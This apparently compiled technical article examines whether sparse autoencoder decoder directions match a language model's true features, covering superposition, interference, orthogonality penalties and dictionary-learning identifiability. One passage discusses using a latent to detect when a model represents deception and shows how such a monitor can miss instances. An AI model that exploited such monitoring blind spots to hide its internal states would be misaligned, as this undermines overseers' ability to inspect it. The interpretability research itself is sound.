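# Sparse autoencoder decoder directions as stand-ins for a model's true features

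## What a sparse autoencoder's decoder is taken to represent

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts that a person can interpret. Each part has a direction, and the SAE's decoder is the matrix that contains all of these directions. SAEs have become a standard tool since 2023 in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers often treat the decoder directions as a list of what the larger network represents, but an SAE can do its training task well even if that interpretation is wrong.

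### Features as directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small models including Pythia-70M, whose activation has 512 entries at the main site studied. Single entries tend to be hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

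The linear representation hypothesis offers a better unit. According to it, a network stores each property it tracks ("mentions a dog", say) as a direction in the space of activations, and the activation is a weighted sum of those directions:

x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here vᵢ is the direction of true feature i, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. A true feature is a variable that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text. Only the step from features to activation is linear.

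A space with n dimensions has room for at most n mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks get past this limit by letting directions overlap, so that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the measured values of features with overlapping directions change too. Interference causes little error overall if features are rarely active, because they are then rarely active at the same time. To show that superposition can happen, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept two of them at right angles and dropped the other three, but when they were rarely active, it stored extra ones along overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues caution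 that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

Suppose three features are represented by unit-length directions in a plane, 120° apart. The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so every pair here has inner product −½. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then x = v₁, and the inner products of x with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Features 2 and 3 therefore have nonzero readings even though they are absent. If strengths can never be negative, setting the negative readings to zero corrects these readings completely, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

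If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. Setting the negative reading to zero leaves the right two features, each at half its true strength. If all three features are equally active, the vectors cancel and x is zero, so no method can distinguish that case from an input with no features.

### What the encoder and the decoder do

An SAE tries to recover the directions and the strengths from activations alone. It consists of two formulas:

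z = σ(Wᵀx + b)  (the encoder)

x̂ = Dz  (the decoder)

The vector z is the code, with one entry for each latent. There are usually many more latents than dimensions in x. Latent i has an encoder direction wᵢ (a column of W), used to compute its entry in the code, and a decoder direction dᵢ (a column of D), which the latent adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most entries of the code to zero. Most implementations also add a constant vector to x̂; subtracting that vector from x beforehand gives the form above.

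The reconstruction is z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, which has the same form as the hypothesis about x. This similarity leads people to interpret dᵢ as vᵢ and zᵢ as aᵢ.

Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues both trained their SAEs by minimising a squared error plus a sparsity penalty, averaged over a large set of activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The number λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the training gives up for a sparser code. Later designs changed the sparsity rule. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest entries of the code and zeroes the rest. It needs no penalty term because the rule already limits the number of active latents on every input, as *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, used a third rule, JumpReLU,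 which zeroes every entry below a learned threshold. The loss penalises the number of entries that remain, and the average of that number over inputs is the SAE's L0.

When training penalises |zᵢ|, the decoder columns have to keep a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the optimiser could shrink the code and lengthen the columns to match, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

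None of these losses includes the true directions or true strengths. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat recovery of the underlying structure as a separate outcome from reconstruction and sparsity in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

The decoder direction is the natural candidate for vᵢ because it only has to be what the latent contributes to x̂. The encoder direction has to distinguish one feature from its neighbours, so it also depends on what those neighbours are. Cunningham and colleagues tied the weights, making W and D the same matrix, partly because they expected the direction that detects a feature and the direction that defines it to be nearly the same. Bricken and colleagues left the weights free and found that the two directions differed. Three of their latents handled different kinds of base64 strings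 (a way of writing binary data as text). These latents had similar decoder directions, but their encoder directions were further apart, which reduces crosstalk.

The encoder still limits which directions the decoder can learn. Hindupur and colleagues show that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. A TopK SAE can form more flexible boundaries, but it activates the same number of latents on every input, which suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions. When they built data that broke these assumptions, the corresponding SAEs missed the concepts. Two SAEs trained on the same layer may therefore learn different dictionaries (full sets of decoder directions) even if their reconstruction error is similar.

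### The Gram matrix

The overlaps within a dictionary fit in a single table, the Gram matrix:

G = DᵀD, with entries Gᵢⱼ = dᵢ·dⱼ

Each diagonal entry of G is the squared length of one decoder direction, which is 1 under the usual normalisation. Each off-diagonal entry is then the cosine of the angle between two directions. It is zero when they are perpendicular, positive when they point partly the same way, and negative when they partly oppose each other. In the three-feature example, G has 1 down the diagonal and −½ everywhere else.

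G describes what happens when someone measures a latent by taking the inner product of an activation with its decoder direction. Write x = Dz + e, where e is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Then

dᵢ·x = zᵢ + (the sum of Gᵢⱼzⱼ over all other latents j) + dᵢ·e

The first term is the wanted coefficient and the sum is interference. If latent j has coefficient 10 and Gᵢⱼ is 0.3, latent j adds 3 to the reading for latent i, even when latent i's own coefficient is zero. Anyone with the SAE's weights can compute G exactly and could try to remove the interference by solving a linear system with it.

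G describes the learned directions, though. The network's own interference depends on the overlaps between the true directions, which nobody can compute without already having those directions. The encoder's readings before the bias and σ depend on WᵀD rather than G. If the encoder directions tilt away from their neighbours, as in the base64 case, the readings can contain less interference than one would predict from G.

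### What counts as ground truth

In synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the true features, so they are known before the SAE is trained. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 interim research report from Conjecture, used random directions as the true features, with twice as many directions as dimensions. Each fake activation was the sum of a few of these directions, each with a random strength. Some features were active more often than others, and some tended to be active together. After training an SAE on these activations, the researchers found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to each true direction, then averaged those similarities to get what they call the mean max cosine similarity.

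The decoder recovered the true directions well as long as λ was within a range spanning almost a factor of ten, which somewhat surprised the researchers. Below that range, the SAE could still reach a low reconstruction error with poor directions, and the researchers could detect this only because they already knew the true ones.

With synthetic data, researchers can also calculate the percentage of features an SAE recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 known features and a cosine of 0.9 as the threshold for recovery, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features at K = 20 and 23.4% at K = 50. No one can calculate this percentage for a language model, because training produces weights without a list of features or a record of how many there are. There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three and declined to commit firmly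 to any of them.

Researchers evaluate SAEs with indirect scores, such as how well a written description of a latent predicts when it fires. Lieberum and colleagues noted in 2024 that the field had no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and got quality scores broadly similar to those for trained models. Random networks still pass along some structure from the text they receive, so the latents may well track something real, but a good score doesn't prove that the SAE has found what the network learned.

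### Four claims in one substitution

Lieberum and colleagues use the word "latents" for the units of an SAE, to keep them apart from the features that a language model may or may not contain. Earlier papers mostly used "feature" for both, which makes the substitution very easy to perform without noticing. It bundles together four claims:

1. *Direction.* Each decoder direction dᵢ matches the direction vⱼ of some true feature, and each true feature has such a match.
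2. *Count.* There are as many latents as true features, one for each.
3. *Firing.* A latent has a non-zero coefficient when its feature is present, and only then.
4. *Strength.* The coefficient zᵢ is proportional to the strength of the feature.

An SAE can have the correct directions and still get the strengths or the firing wrong. In the earlier example of three directions in the plane, suppose D equals the true directions, W equals D, and the SAE has a ReLU and no bias. When features 1 and 2 are active at strength 1, the code is (½, ½, 0). The directions, the count and the firing are correct, but the strengths are half what they should be. When all three features are equally active, the code is zero everywhere, so the firing is wrong too.

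In practice, people rely most on the direction claim. Anyone who steers a model by adding a multiple of dᵢ to its activations, removes a latent by subtracting zᵢdᵢ, or traces which latents in one layer drive a latent in the next is assuming that dᵢ points the right way. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly aimed for a dictionary that contains a direction approximately equal to each of the network's unknown "ground truth" features. In support, they edited activations of Pythia-410M on a task about who receives an object in a sentence, and reached a given change in the output with fewer and smaller edits than principal component analysis (a standard method that yields perpendicular directions) needed. This is decent evidence that the directions are useful, but the experiment had no true directions to compare them with.

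Their goal also requires every true feature to have a matching latent but leaves open whether every latent has a matching feature. The mean max cosine similarity doesn't test this either, since it ignores any decoder direction that isn't the best match for a true feature. In Conjecture's toy data, dictionaries up to eight times too large still recovered the true directions almost completely. Such a dictionary can therefore greatly overstate the number of features. This matters to anyone who estimates how many concepts a layer holds, or compares two models by the share of latents they have in common. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and the larger ones yielded more latents, and rarer ones. Some of that growth may be new features. Some of it is feature splitting, in which several latents divide up what one latent covered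 in a smaller dictionary. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size, so size alone can hardly serve as a measurement of how many features there are.

To be useful for detecting when a model represents deception, a latent must fire whenever that feature is present (sensitivity) and not otherwise (specificity). Bricken and colleagues tested both properties on a latent for Arabic script. Its specificity was good, since Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, rising to 98% at high coefficients. Its sensitivity was weaker. In the random examples they examined, the latent didn't fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", and another Arabic latent fired on exactly those tokens. Someone monitoring only the first latent would have wrongly concluded that those tokens weren't Arabic. Bricken and colleagues chose this latent because it was easy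 to check, so a typical latent may do worse.

Analysts use a latent's coefficient zᵢ as a measure of the feature's strength when they split an activation into shares, rank latents by their contribution, or compare how active a latent is on two inputs. The training penalty on |zᵢ| directly biases this measure. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a simple example, an SAE with one latent, λ = 1 and a feature of strength 1. Training minimises (1 − z)² + z, which has its minimum at z = ½, so the coefficient is half the true value even if the direction is exactly right. They call this shrinkage, and designed an SAE that detects a feature and estimates its size in separate steps, so that the penalty applies only to detection. In their tests this removed the shrinkage. Rescaling the coefficients of an ordinary SAE after training may not be enough, because the penalty may also have moved the encoder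 and decoder directions away from their best values.

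## Why decoder directions are not orthogonal

An SAE's decoder directions cannot all be perpendicular when it has more latents than the activation has dimensions, so plain inner products with those directions can contain interference. But the directions in trained dictionaries overlap more than the number of latents requires. One reason is that training does little to reduce overlap between latents that rarely fire together. Another may be that the language model stores related concepts along similar directions, in which case a perpendicular dictionary would be wrong.

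### How much overlap is unavoidable

Let p be the number of latents and d (without a subscript) the number of dimensions. G has p rows and p columns, but the decoder directions it is computed from lie in d dimensions, so its rank is at most d and at most d of its p eigenvalues are non-zero.

The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is p. Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries of G. When numbers have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal, so the squared entries of G add up to at least d × (p/d)² = p²/d. Subtracting the p ones on the diagonal and dividing by the p(p − 1) other entries gives the smallest possible average squared cosine:

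(p²/d − p) / (p(p − 1)) = (p − d) / (d(p − 1))

The root-mean-square cosine between pairs of p directions in d dimensions, with p > d, is at least √((p − d)/(d(p − 1))), the Welch bound. The largest absolute cosine between any two directions, called the dictionary's mutual coherence, is at least as large as the root mean square, so it can't be below the bound either. For three directions in a plane the bound is ½. Directions 120° apart have absolute cosines of exactly ½, so they overlap as little as possible.

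For an SAE with 16,384 latents trained on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, which have 2,304 entries, the Welch bound is √(14,080 / (2,304 × 16,383)), or about 0.019, which corresponds to an angle of 88.9°. An infinitely large dictionary would raise the bound only to 0.021. Random directions have a root-mean-square cosine of 0.021, which is almost as low as the best possible arrangement would give.

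Packing alone requires very little overlap between any two directions, but the overlaps can add up. Suppose 40 latents fire at strength 10 and every pair of their decoder directions has a cosine of 0.019 in absolute value. The other 39 latents add about 7.4 to a latent's reading if all the cosines are positive, and typically shift it up or down by about 1.2 if the signs are random.

Because G has low rank, it also has no inverse. At least 14,080 of its eigenvalues are zero, so many combinations of coefficients have contributions that cancel exactly, as equal amounts of the three directions in the plane do. Adding such a combination to a code leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

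### How much overlap trained dictionaries have

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) measures the cosine between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These cosines are substantially higher than the value of about 0.08 that would be typical for nearest neighbours among 16,384 random directions. Very few are extreme, although some of the SAEs have between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour has a cosine above 0.97 (an angle of less than about 14°). In SAEs trained on Inception-v1, an image classifier, a meaningful fraction of latents have a neighbour that close.

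Decoder directions look much closer to orthogonal when cosines are averaged over all pairs. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, reports the mean absolute cosine for SAEs trained on two models of single-cell biology. Depending on the layer, it is between 0.033 and 0.040 for Geneformer (4,608 latents, 1,152 dimensions) and between 0.038 and 0.049 for scGPT (2,048 latents, 512 dimensions). Random directions would give about 0.024 and 0.035, respectively. Kendiukhov calls the separation in Geneformer excellent, which is fair for the typical pair. But each Geneformer dictionary has over ten million pairs, so a hundred near-duplicates would barely change the mean. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses the same average as a measure of SAEs, where it can also hide a small number of near-duplicates.

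Some overlaps are strongly negative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes pairs of latents in which the two encoder directions have a cosine near −1, and so do the two decoder directions. Coefficients usually can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents with opposite directions to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) measures a dictionary's quality by its mutual coherence, ε. It derives a ceiling for ε of √(20 ln p / d), about 0.29 for the Gemma example, from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about how well a space with few dimensions can preserve distances. It reports that trained decoders often exceed this ceiling and concludes that they can be highly unreliable. I don't think that follows, because the lemma guarantees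 that a dictionary below the ceiling exists but gives no evidence that the language model uses one. Also, a single close pair of directions among 134 million is enough to put a decoder over the ceiling.

Their theorem linking ε to the code has a related weakness. It bounds the squared length of the code between ‖x‖²/(1 + ε(p − 1)) and ‖x‖²/(1 − ε(p − 1)). Even at the Welch bound, ε(p − 1) is about 316 in the Gemma example, so the second denominator is negative and the theorem sets no upper limit. This happens because the proof allows all p latents to fire at once. If only 40 fire, 39 can replace p − 1, and the product falls to about 0.75, which makes the denominator positive and restores the upper limit.

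*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) measures overlap with dᵢᵀSdⱼ instead of dᵢ·dⱼ, where S = (DDᵀ)⁻¹. It rescales the results so that each direction has length 1, and reports that the directions are approximately orthogonal. Much of this near-orthogonality comes from the measure itself. If every direction needs the same rescaling, the average squared cosine equals the square of the Welch bound for any dictionary. Individual pairs can still overlap strongly.

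### Overlap matters to the loss when latents fire together

The squared reconstruction error expands to

‖x − x̂‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 Σᵢ zᵢ(dᵢ·x) + Σᵢ zᵢ² + 2 Σ Gᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

where the last sum runs over pairs of different latents. The cosine Gᵢⱼ appears only in that sum, multiplied by both coefficients. If either latent is off, the term is zero, however large the cosine.

Suppose two unit decoder directions, d₁ and d₂, have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and the SAE has tied weights (the same matrix for encoder and decoder) and no bias. On an input x = d₁, the readings are 1 and 0.3. If the sparsity rule switches off the second latent, the reconstruction is perfect. On an input x = d₁ + d₂, both readings are 1.3, so the reconstruction is 30% too long and the squared error is 0.234. Training therefore pushes the two directions apart only on inputs that contain both.

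Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, turn this into a measure called effective interference:

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Here ρ is the cosine between the two directions, π is the fraction of inputs on which both latents fire, and M is the average of zᵢzⱼ on those inputs. Two latents that never fire together have an effective interference of zero, even if their cosine is 0.9. If two latents have a cosine of 0.05 but fire together on 1% of inputs, with an average product of 100, their effective interference is 0.05. Mutual coherence gives an upper limit on I once π and M are known, but the limit is loose if the pairs that often fire together aren't the ones that overlap most.

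Positive interference makes the reconstruction x̂ longer than the separate contributions would suggest, and negative interference makes it shorter. Costa and Tolooshams call these constructive and destructive interference. Either kind can make the reconstruction better or worse, because the error also depends on how well x̂ lines up with x.

They then ask what training does to the overlaps in a tied SAE with unit-length directions and no bias. For a given set S of active latents, the best code satisfies D_Sᵀx = G_S z_S, where G_S = D_SᵀD_S contains the overlaps between their directions. The tied encoder computes z_S = D_Sᵀx, which is the best code only if z_S = G_S z_S. With two active latents, the first row is z₁ = z₁ + ρz₂, so their overlap ρ must be zero. With more, positive and negative overlaps can cancel on one input, but if the codes vary enough across inputs, G_S must be the identity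 matrix.

Gradient descent moves in the same direction. After one small step on an input where both latents fire, the new cosine is approximately

ρ × (1 − 2η‖z₁d₁ − z₂d₂‖²)

where η is the step size. The cosine shrinks unless it is already zero or the two contributions are identical. The proof covers two active latents, one input and a step small enough to leave the same latents active. It doesn't show that a full training run ends with orthogonal directions, and it gives no reason for latents that never fire together to separate.

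### How the encoder accommodates overlap

Most SAEs have fewer constraints than this one, and each extra freedom gives training a way to reduce the error without separating the directions. In the example with a cosine of 0.3, both readings were 1.3 when they should have been 1:

- A bias of −0.3 corrects them. In general the bias can cancel the average interference on inputs where the latent fires, but not the interference on each input. If the second latent's strength rises to 2, the first latent's corrected reading is 1.3 again.
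- An encoder gain, a number that multiplies the encoder direction, corrects them if it equals 1/1.3, or about 0.77.
- An untied encoder can use a different direction altogether. The vector w₁ = (d₁ − 0.3d₂)/0.91 has inner product 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂, so it reads the first latent correctly at any strength of the second. Each set of active latents needs its own such vectors, however, and the SAE has only one encoder, which has to compromise.

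Costa and Tolooshams tested these predictions on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 entries. They trained each SAE on 200 million tokens, with 16,384 latents and about 40 active per token. Besides TopK and JumpReLU, they used BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch, and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size.

During training, the total squared overlap across the dictionary rose, while the squared effective interference fell from its peak. The rise is less surprising given that the directions started out random, with overlap already so close to the Welch bound of 0.035 that it could hardly fall further. The fall in effective interference is better evidence that training separates the latents that fire together. These curves average three runs with different random seeds, and the other experiments used one seed each.

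In the tied SAEs without bias, the pairs with the largest πM had cosines near zero or somewhat below it. With a bias, a gain or an untied encoder, some of these pairs had clearly positive cosines. The learned biases and gains were also close to the values the theory predicts, more so for TopK and BatchTopK than for the other two designs. In the untied SAEs, the inner products between one latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction stayed near zero for the pairs with the largest πM, even where the decoder directions overlapped. This fits the base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found, which had similar decoder directions but more distinct encoder directions.

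Keeping co-active directions apart makes reconstruction worse. The table gives the percentage of variance that the SAEs of Costa and Tolooshams failed to reconstruct on 2 million held-out tokens.

| Encoder | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 11.8 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Tied, with bias | 8.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.6 |
| Tied, with gain | 9.1 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 8.7 |
| Tied, with both | 8.5 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
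| Untied | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

A bias alone achieves most of the improvement. The untied SAEs reconstruct slightly better still and have the most constructive interference. Their constructive and destructive terms together amount to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, with a net effect of about 15–25%, so interference on this scale is a normal part of how these SAEs reconstruct activations.

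Costa and Tolooshams found the same pattern in SAEs that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and released with SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs. Interference was generally even higher in these SAEs, but they differ in several parts of their training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Overlap between related concepts

Overlap between decoder directions can be a side effect of limited space, which the encoder can work around, but it may also correctly reflect relationships in the data. Costa and Tolooshams cite work by Ivanov and colleagues that distinguishes this kind of overlap from incidental overlap between unrelated concepts that happen to share space.

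For example, researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven days were evenly spaced, neighbouring days would have a cosine of 0.62, and days three apart a cosine of −0.90. A decoder with one accurate latent per day would have these cosines in its Gram matrix, and they would reflect the order of the week. Making the seven directions perpendicular would remove that information, because every pair of days would then have a cosine of 0.

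Related concepts can also overlap because they share a component. If the directions for "dog" and "cat" are each the sum of a shared "animal" part and a part of their own, and all three parts are perpendicular and equally long, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Training on a text that mentions only one of the animals does not push the directions apart.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found families of latents that behave somewhat like this. They trained SAEs on embeddings (vectors that summarise a whole text) of 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts. Each family had a general parent latent and more specific children. In astronomy, the parent fired with its children about 7 to 12 times as often as the children fired with each other, depending on the SAE. In machine learning, the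 ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. The method favours this pattern because it builds the families from co-firing, and the ratios don't measure the cosine similarity between the children's decoder directions. But they suggest that latents can be related and still rarely fire together, in which case training on the reconstruction loss may not reduce the overlap between their directions.

Some evidence links strong overlap between decoder directions to similar meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variance in how similarly the two latents fired. However, each pair has one latent from each SAE, and both SAEs can have a latent for the same feature. Sparsity discourages such duplication within a single SAE.

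*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that non-orthogonal directions encode how concepts combine. Claflin trained an SAE on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B jointly with an extra network that models combinations of latents, and reconstruction error fell by 41.3%. But the joint model's directions were about as orthogonal as those of an ordinary SAE. The result suggests that a plain sum of latents misses something, but only weakly supports the idea that the missing part lies in the overlaps between directions.

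In 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 between two decoder directions is more than 14 times the typical cosine between random directions, large enough to rule out chance. But the size of the cosine doesn't show whether the overlap reflects a real relationship in the language model or comes from the SAE, for instance when feature splitting produces several nearly parallel latents for one feature.

### Penalising overlap during training

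Some researchers add a penalty to the loss that pushes all decoder directions apart. In 2025, Korznikov and colleagues used one in OrtSAE (orthogonal sparse autoencoder), which they present as a way to uncover atomic features, meaning features that aren't blends of simpler ones. The argument for this penalty is that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, so training needs a further criterion to select the true one. Lee and colleagues credit this argument to a 2024 essay by Demian Till and note that Till neither formalized it nor tested it empirically.

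A penalty on overlap between decoder directions can help if the true directions are nearly perpendicular and the SAE has learned duplicates or blends. Separating the latents would then bring them closer to the true features. It would also make plain inner products more accurate and let a researcher change one latent with less effect on the readings of the others.

Whether a penalty on overlap between decoder directions removes duplicates depends on its form. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) adds the sum of the squared inner products between decoder directions, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. Consider four unit-length directions in a plane. If they are spaced 45° apart, the squared cosines of the six pairs add up to 2. If they are two perpendicular directions, each listed twice, the squared cosines also add up to 2. This is the smallest total that four directions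 in a plane can have, so both arrangements minimize the penalty, and only the reconstruction loss can favor the even spread over exact duplicates or the reverse.

The penalty may also separate directions that ought to overlap. For example, if the true directions for "dog" and "cat" are 60° apart and the penalty turns the two decoder directions outwards equally until they are perpendicular, each ends up 15° from its true direction. When "dog" appears alone, the SAE can use only the "dog" latent, which loses 6.7% of the feature's squared length, or it can add the "cat" latent at 26% of the feature's strength, which reconstructs the feature perfectly but falsely detects "cat". A third latent for "animal" could avoid both errors, but then every mention of a dog would need two latents. That description may be more useful, but it may equally be one that the language model doesn't use.

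A high orthogonality score therefore can't show that a penalty has improved a dictionary. Researchers need data with known, overlapping true directions to check whether the penalty preserves the overlap or removes it.

One alternative is to penalise the crosstalk without forcing the decoder directions to be orthogonal. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) pushes each top-level latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to the others' decoder directions, to prevent redundancy such as several latents for "dog". Exact duplicates can't satisfy this condition, because an encoder direction that detects one copy must also detect the other. Latents for "dog" and "cat" can satisfy it while their decoder directions keep their cosine of 0.5. Another alternative, used in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), is an SAE that picks its latents one at a time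 and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. Each subtraction makes the remainder of the activation perpendicular to the latent just picked, so the decoder directions can still overlap.

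## What training for reconstruction can and cannot identify

Without a penalty on overlap, sparsity is the only part of the training loss that favors one dictionary over another when both reconstruct equally well. Whether it favors the true directions depends on how the true features occur in the data.

### Reconstruction alone fixes only a subspace

The ambiguity is easiest to see in an autoencoder that has no σ and no bias and uses one matrix W for both encoding and decoding. Let W have r perpendicular columns of length 1, with r smaller than the number of dimensions d. The code is z = Wᵀx and the reconstruction is WWᵀx. Now replace W with WQ, where Q is any r × r orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). Since QQᵀ is the identity,

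x̂ = (WQ)(WQ)ᵀx = WQQᵀWᵀx = WWᵀx

Multiplying a linear autoencoder's decoder matrix on the right by an orthogonal matrix Q, and changing its r-dimensional code from z to Qᵀz, leaves the reconstruction of every input the same. Minimising the squared error therefore determines only the r-dimensional subspace in which the activations vary most, because every set of perpendicular directions that spans this subspace gives the same error.

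Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, use this argument to explain a result about real SAEs. They trained language models over five generations, each on text written by the previous one, and fine-tuned an SAE on each generation. Fine-tuning largely restored reconstruction quality. On Pythia-160M, it also restored the performance of classifiers that used the whole code, but classifiers that used only the top one, two or five latents still did worse than in a matched model trained on real text. A rotation would have this effect, because it keeps the information in the code but spreads it over more latents. However, the argument shows only that such spreading is possible. The results for Gemma 2 2B also varied by layer and by measure.

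Adding a ReLU doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose the activation space has d dimensions and the autoencoder has 2d latents, one along each axis and one in each opposite direction. With tied weights and no bias, it reconstructs every activation exactly, and it still does if all the latent directions are rotated together by any amount.

A sparsity penalty can distinguish between sets of directions that reconstruct the inputs equally well. Suppose two perpendicular features each have strength 1 when active, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients. With the true directions, the penalty is 1 for an input that contains one feature and 2 for an input that contains both. With the directions rotated by 45°, it is √2, or about 1.41, for every such input. The true directions therefore have a lower average penalty only if more than about 59% of these inputs contain a single feature.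 If more than about 41% contain both, the average penalty is lower for the directions of the features' sum and difference.

A wider SAE can also keep both true directions and add a third latent along their sum. This reduces the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.41 on inputs with both features and leaves it at 1 on inputs with only one. The resulting dictionary is sparser than the true one if the two features ever occur together.

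### When sparse codes determine the directions

Mathematicians studied this problem under the name of dictionary learning long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every data point is an exact sum of at most k true directions, out of p in total. They prove that any other dictionary that reconstructs all the data with at most k directions per point must be the true one, except for the order and scale of its columns, if two conditions hold:

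- No two different codes with at most k active features produce the same activation. Equivalently, any 2k of the true directions are linearly independent.
- The data contain enough points from every possible combination of k features.

When k = 1, each data point is a multiple of one true direction, so a dictionary that reconstructs it with a single latent must contain that direction. When k = 2, the points that contain features 1 and 2 fill a plane, and the points that contain features 1 and 3 fill another. The two planes meet in a line along the direction of feature 1.

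Features have to occur in varying combinations for their directions to be identified. Suppose "labrador" never occurs without "dog". Every subspace spanned by co-occurring features that contains the labrador direction also contains the dog direction, so intersecting these subspaces cannot isolate the labrador direction. A latent for "labrador plus some amount of dog" reconstructs the data equally well with no more active latents.

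With 16,384 features and 40 active at a time, there are more than 10¹²⁰ possible combinations of active features. Hillar and Sommer's theorem for randomly drawn codes assumes 41 points from each, while Costa and Tolooshams trained their SAEs on 200 million tokens. The theorem's sample size is sufficient but not necessary. In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show that a much smaller number of combinations, polynomial in the size of the problem, can be enough. Their guarantees also allow for noise, and some or all of the directions can still be recoverable when the independence condition fails or the dictionary is too large.

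Probabilistic theorems need far less data because they assume more about the codes. According to *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018), roughly p log p samples suffice for recovery if k grows no faster than the square root of p. For 2,304 directions, that is on the order of 18,000 samples. But the theorems behind this figure assume that features occur at random and with random strengths, and that there are no more directions than dimensions.

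The independence condition is hard to check. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that finding the smallest linearly dependent set of directions is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large dictionaries. A simple but strict test uses mutual coherence, μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. Any 2k directions are independent if (2k − 1)μ is below 1. In the earlier Gemma example, μ can't be lower than about 0.019, so the test can't confirm the condition for more than 26 active features in any dictionary of that size. If even one pair has a cosine of 0.3, the limit drops to two. But a dictionary can fail this test and still satisfy the condition. Almost any randomly chosen dictionary in 2,304 dimensions satisfies it for up to 1,152 active features, although sets of directions that are nearly dependent make recovery very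 sensitive to noise.

### Conditions that language models are likely to break

Nobody can check these conditions on a language model's true features, but there are reasons to doubt each of them.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* reports a 2025 result that a TopK SAE's features are unique, up to order and scale, if the SAE achieves exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error. This guarantee doesn't cover trained SAEs, because they leave part of the activations unexplained. Exact sparsity is even less plausible, since some of the dense latents found in Gemma 2 fire on up to half of all tokens.

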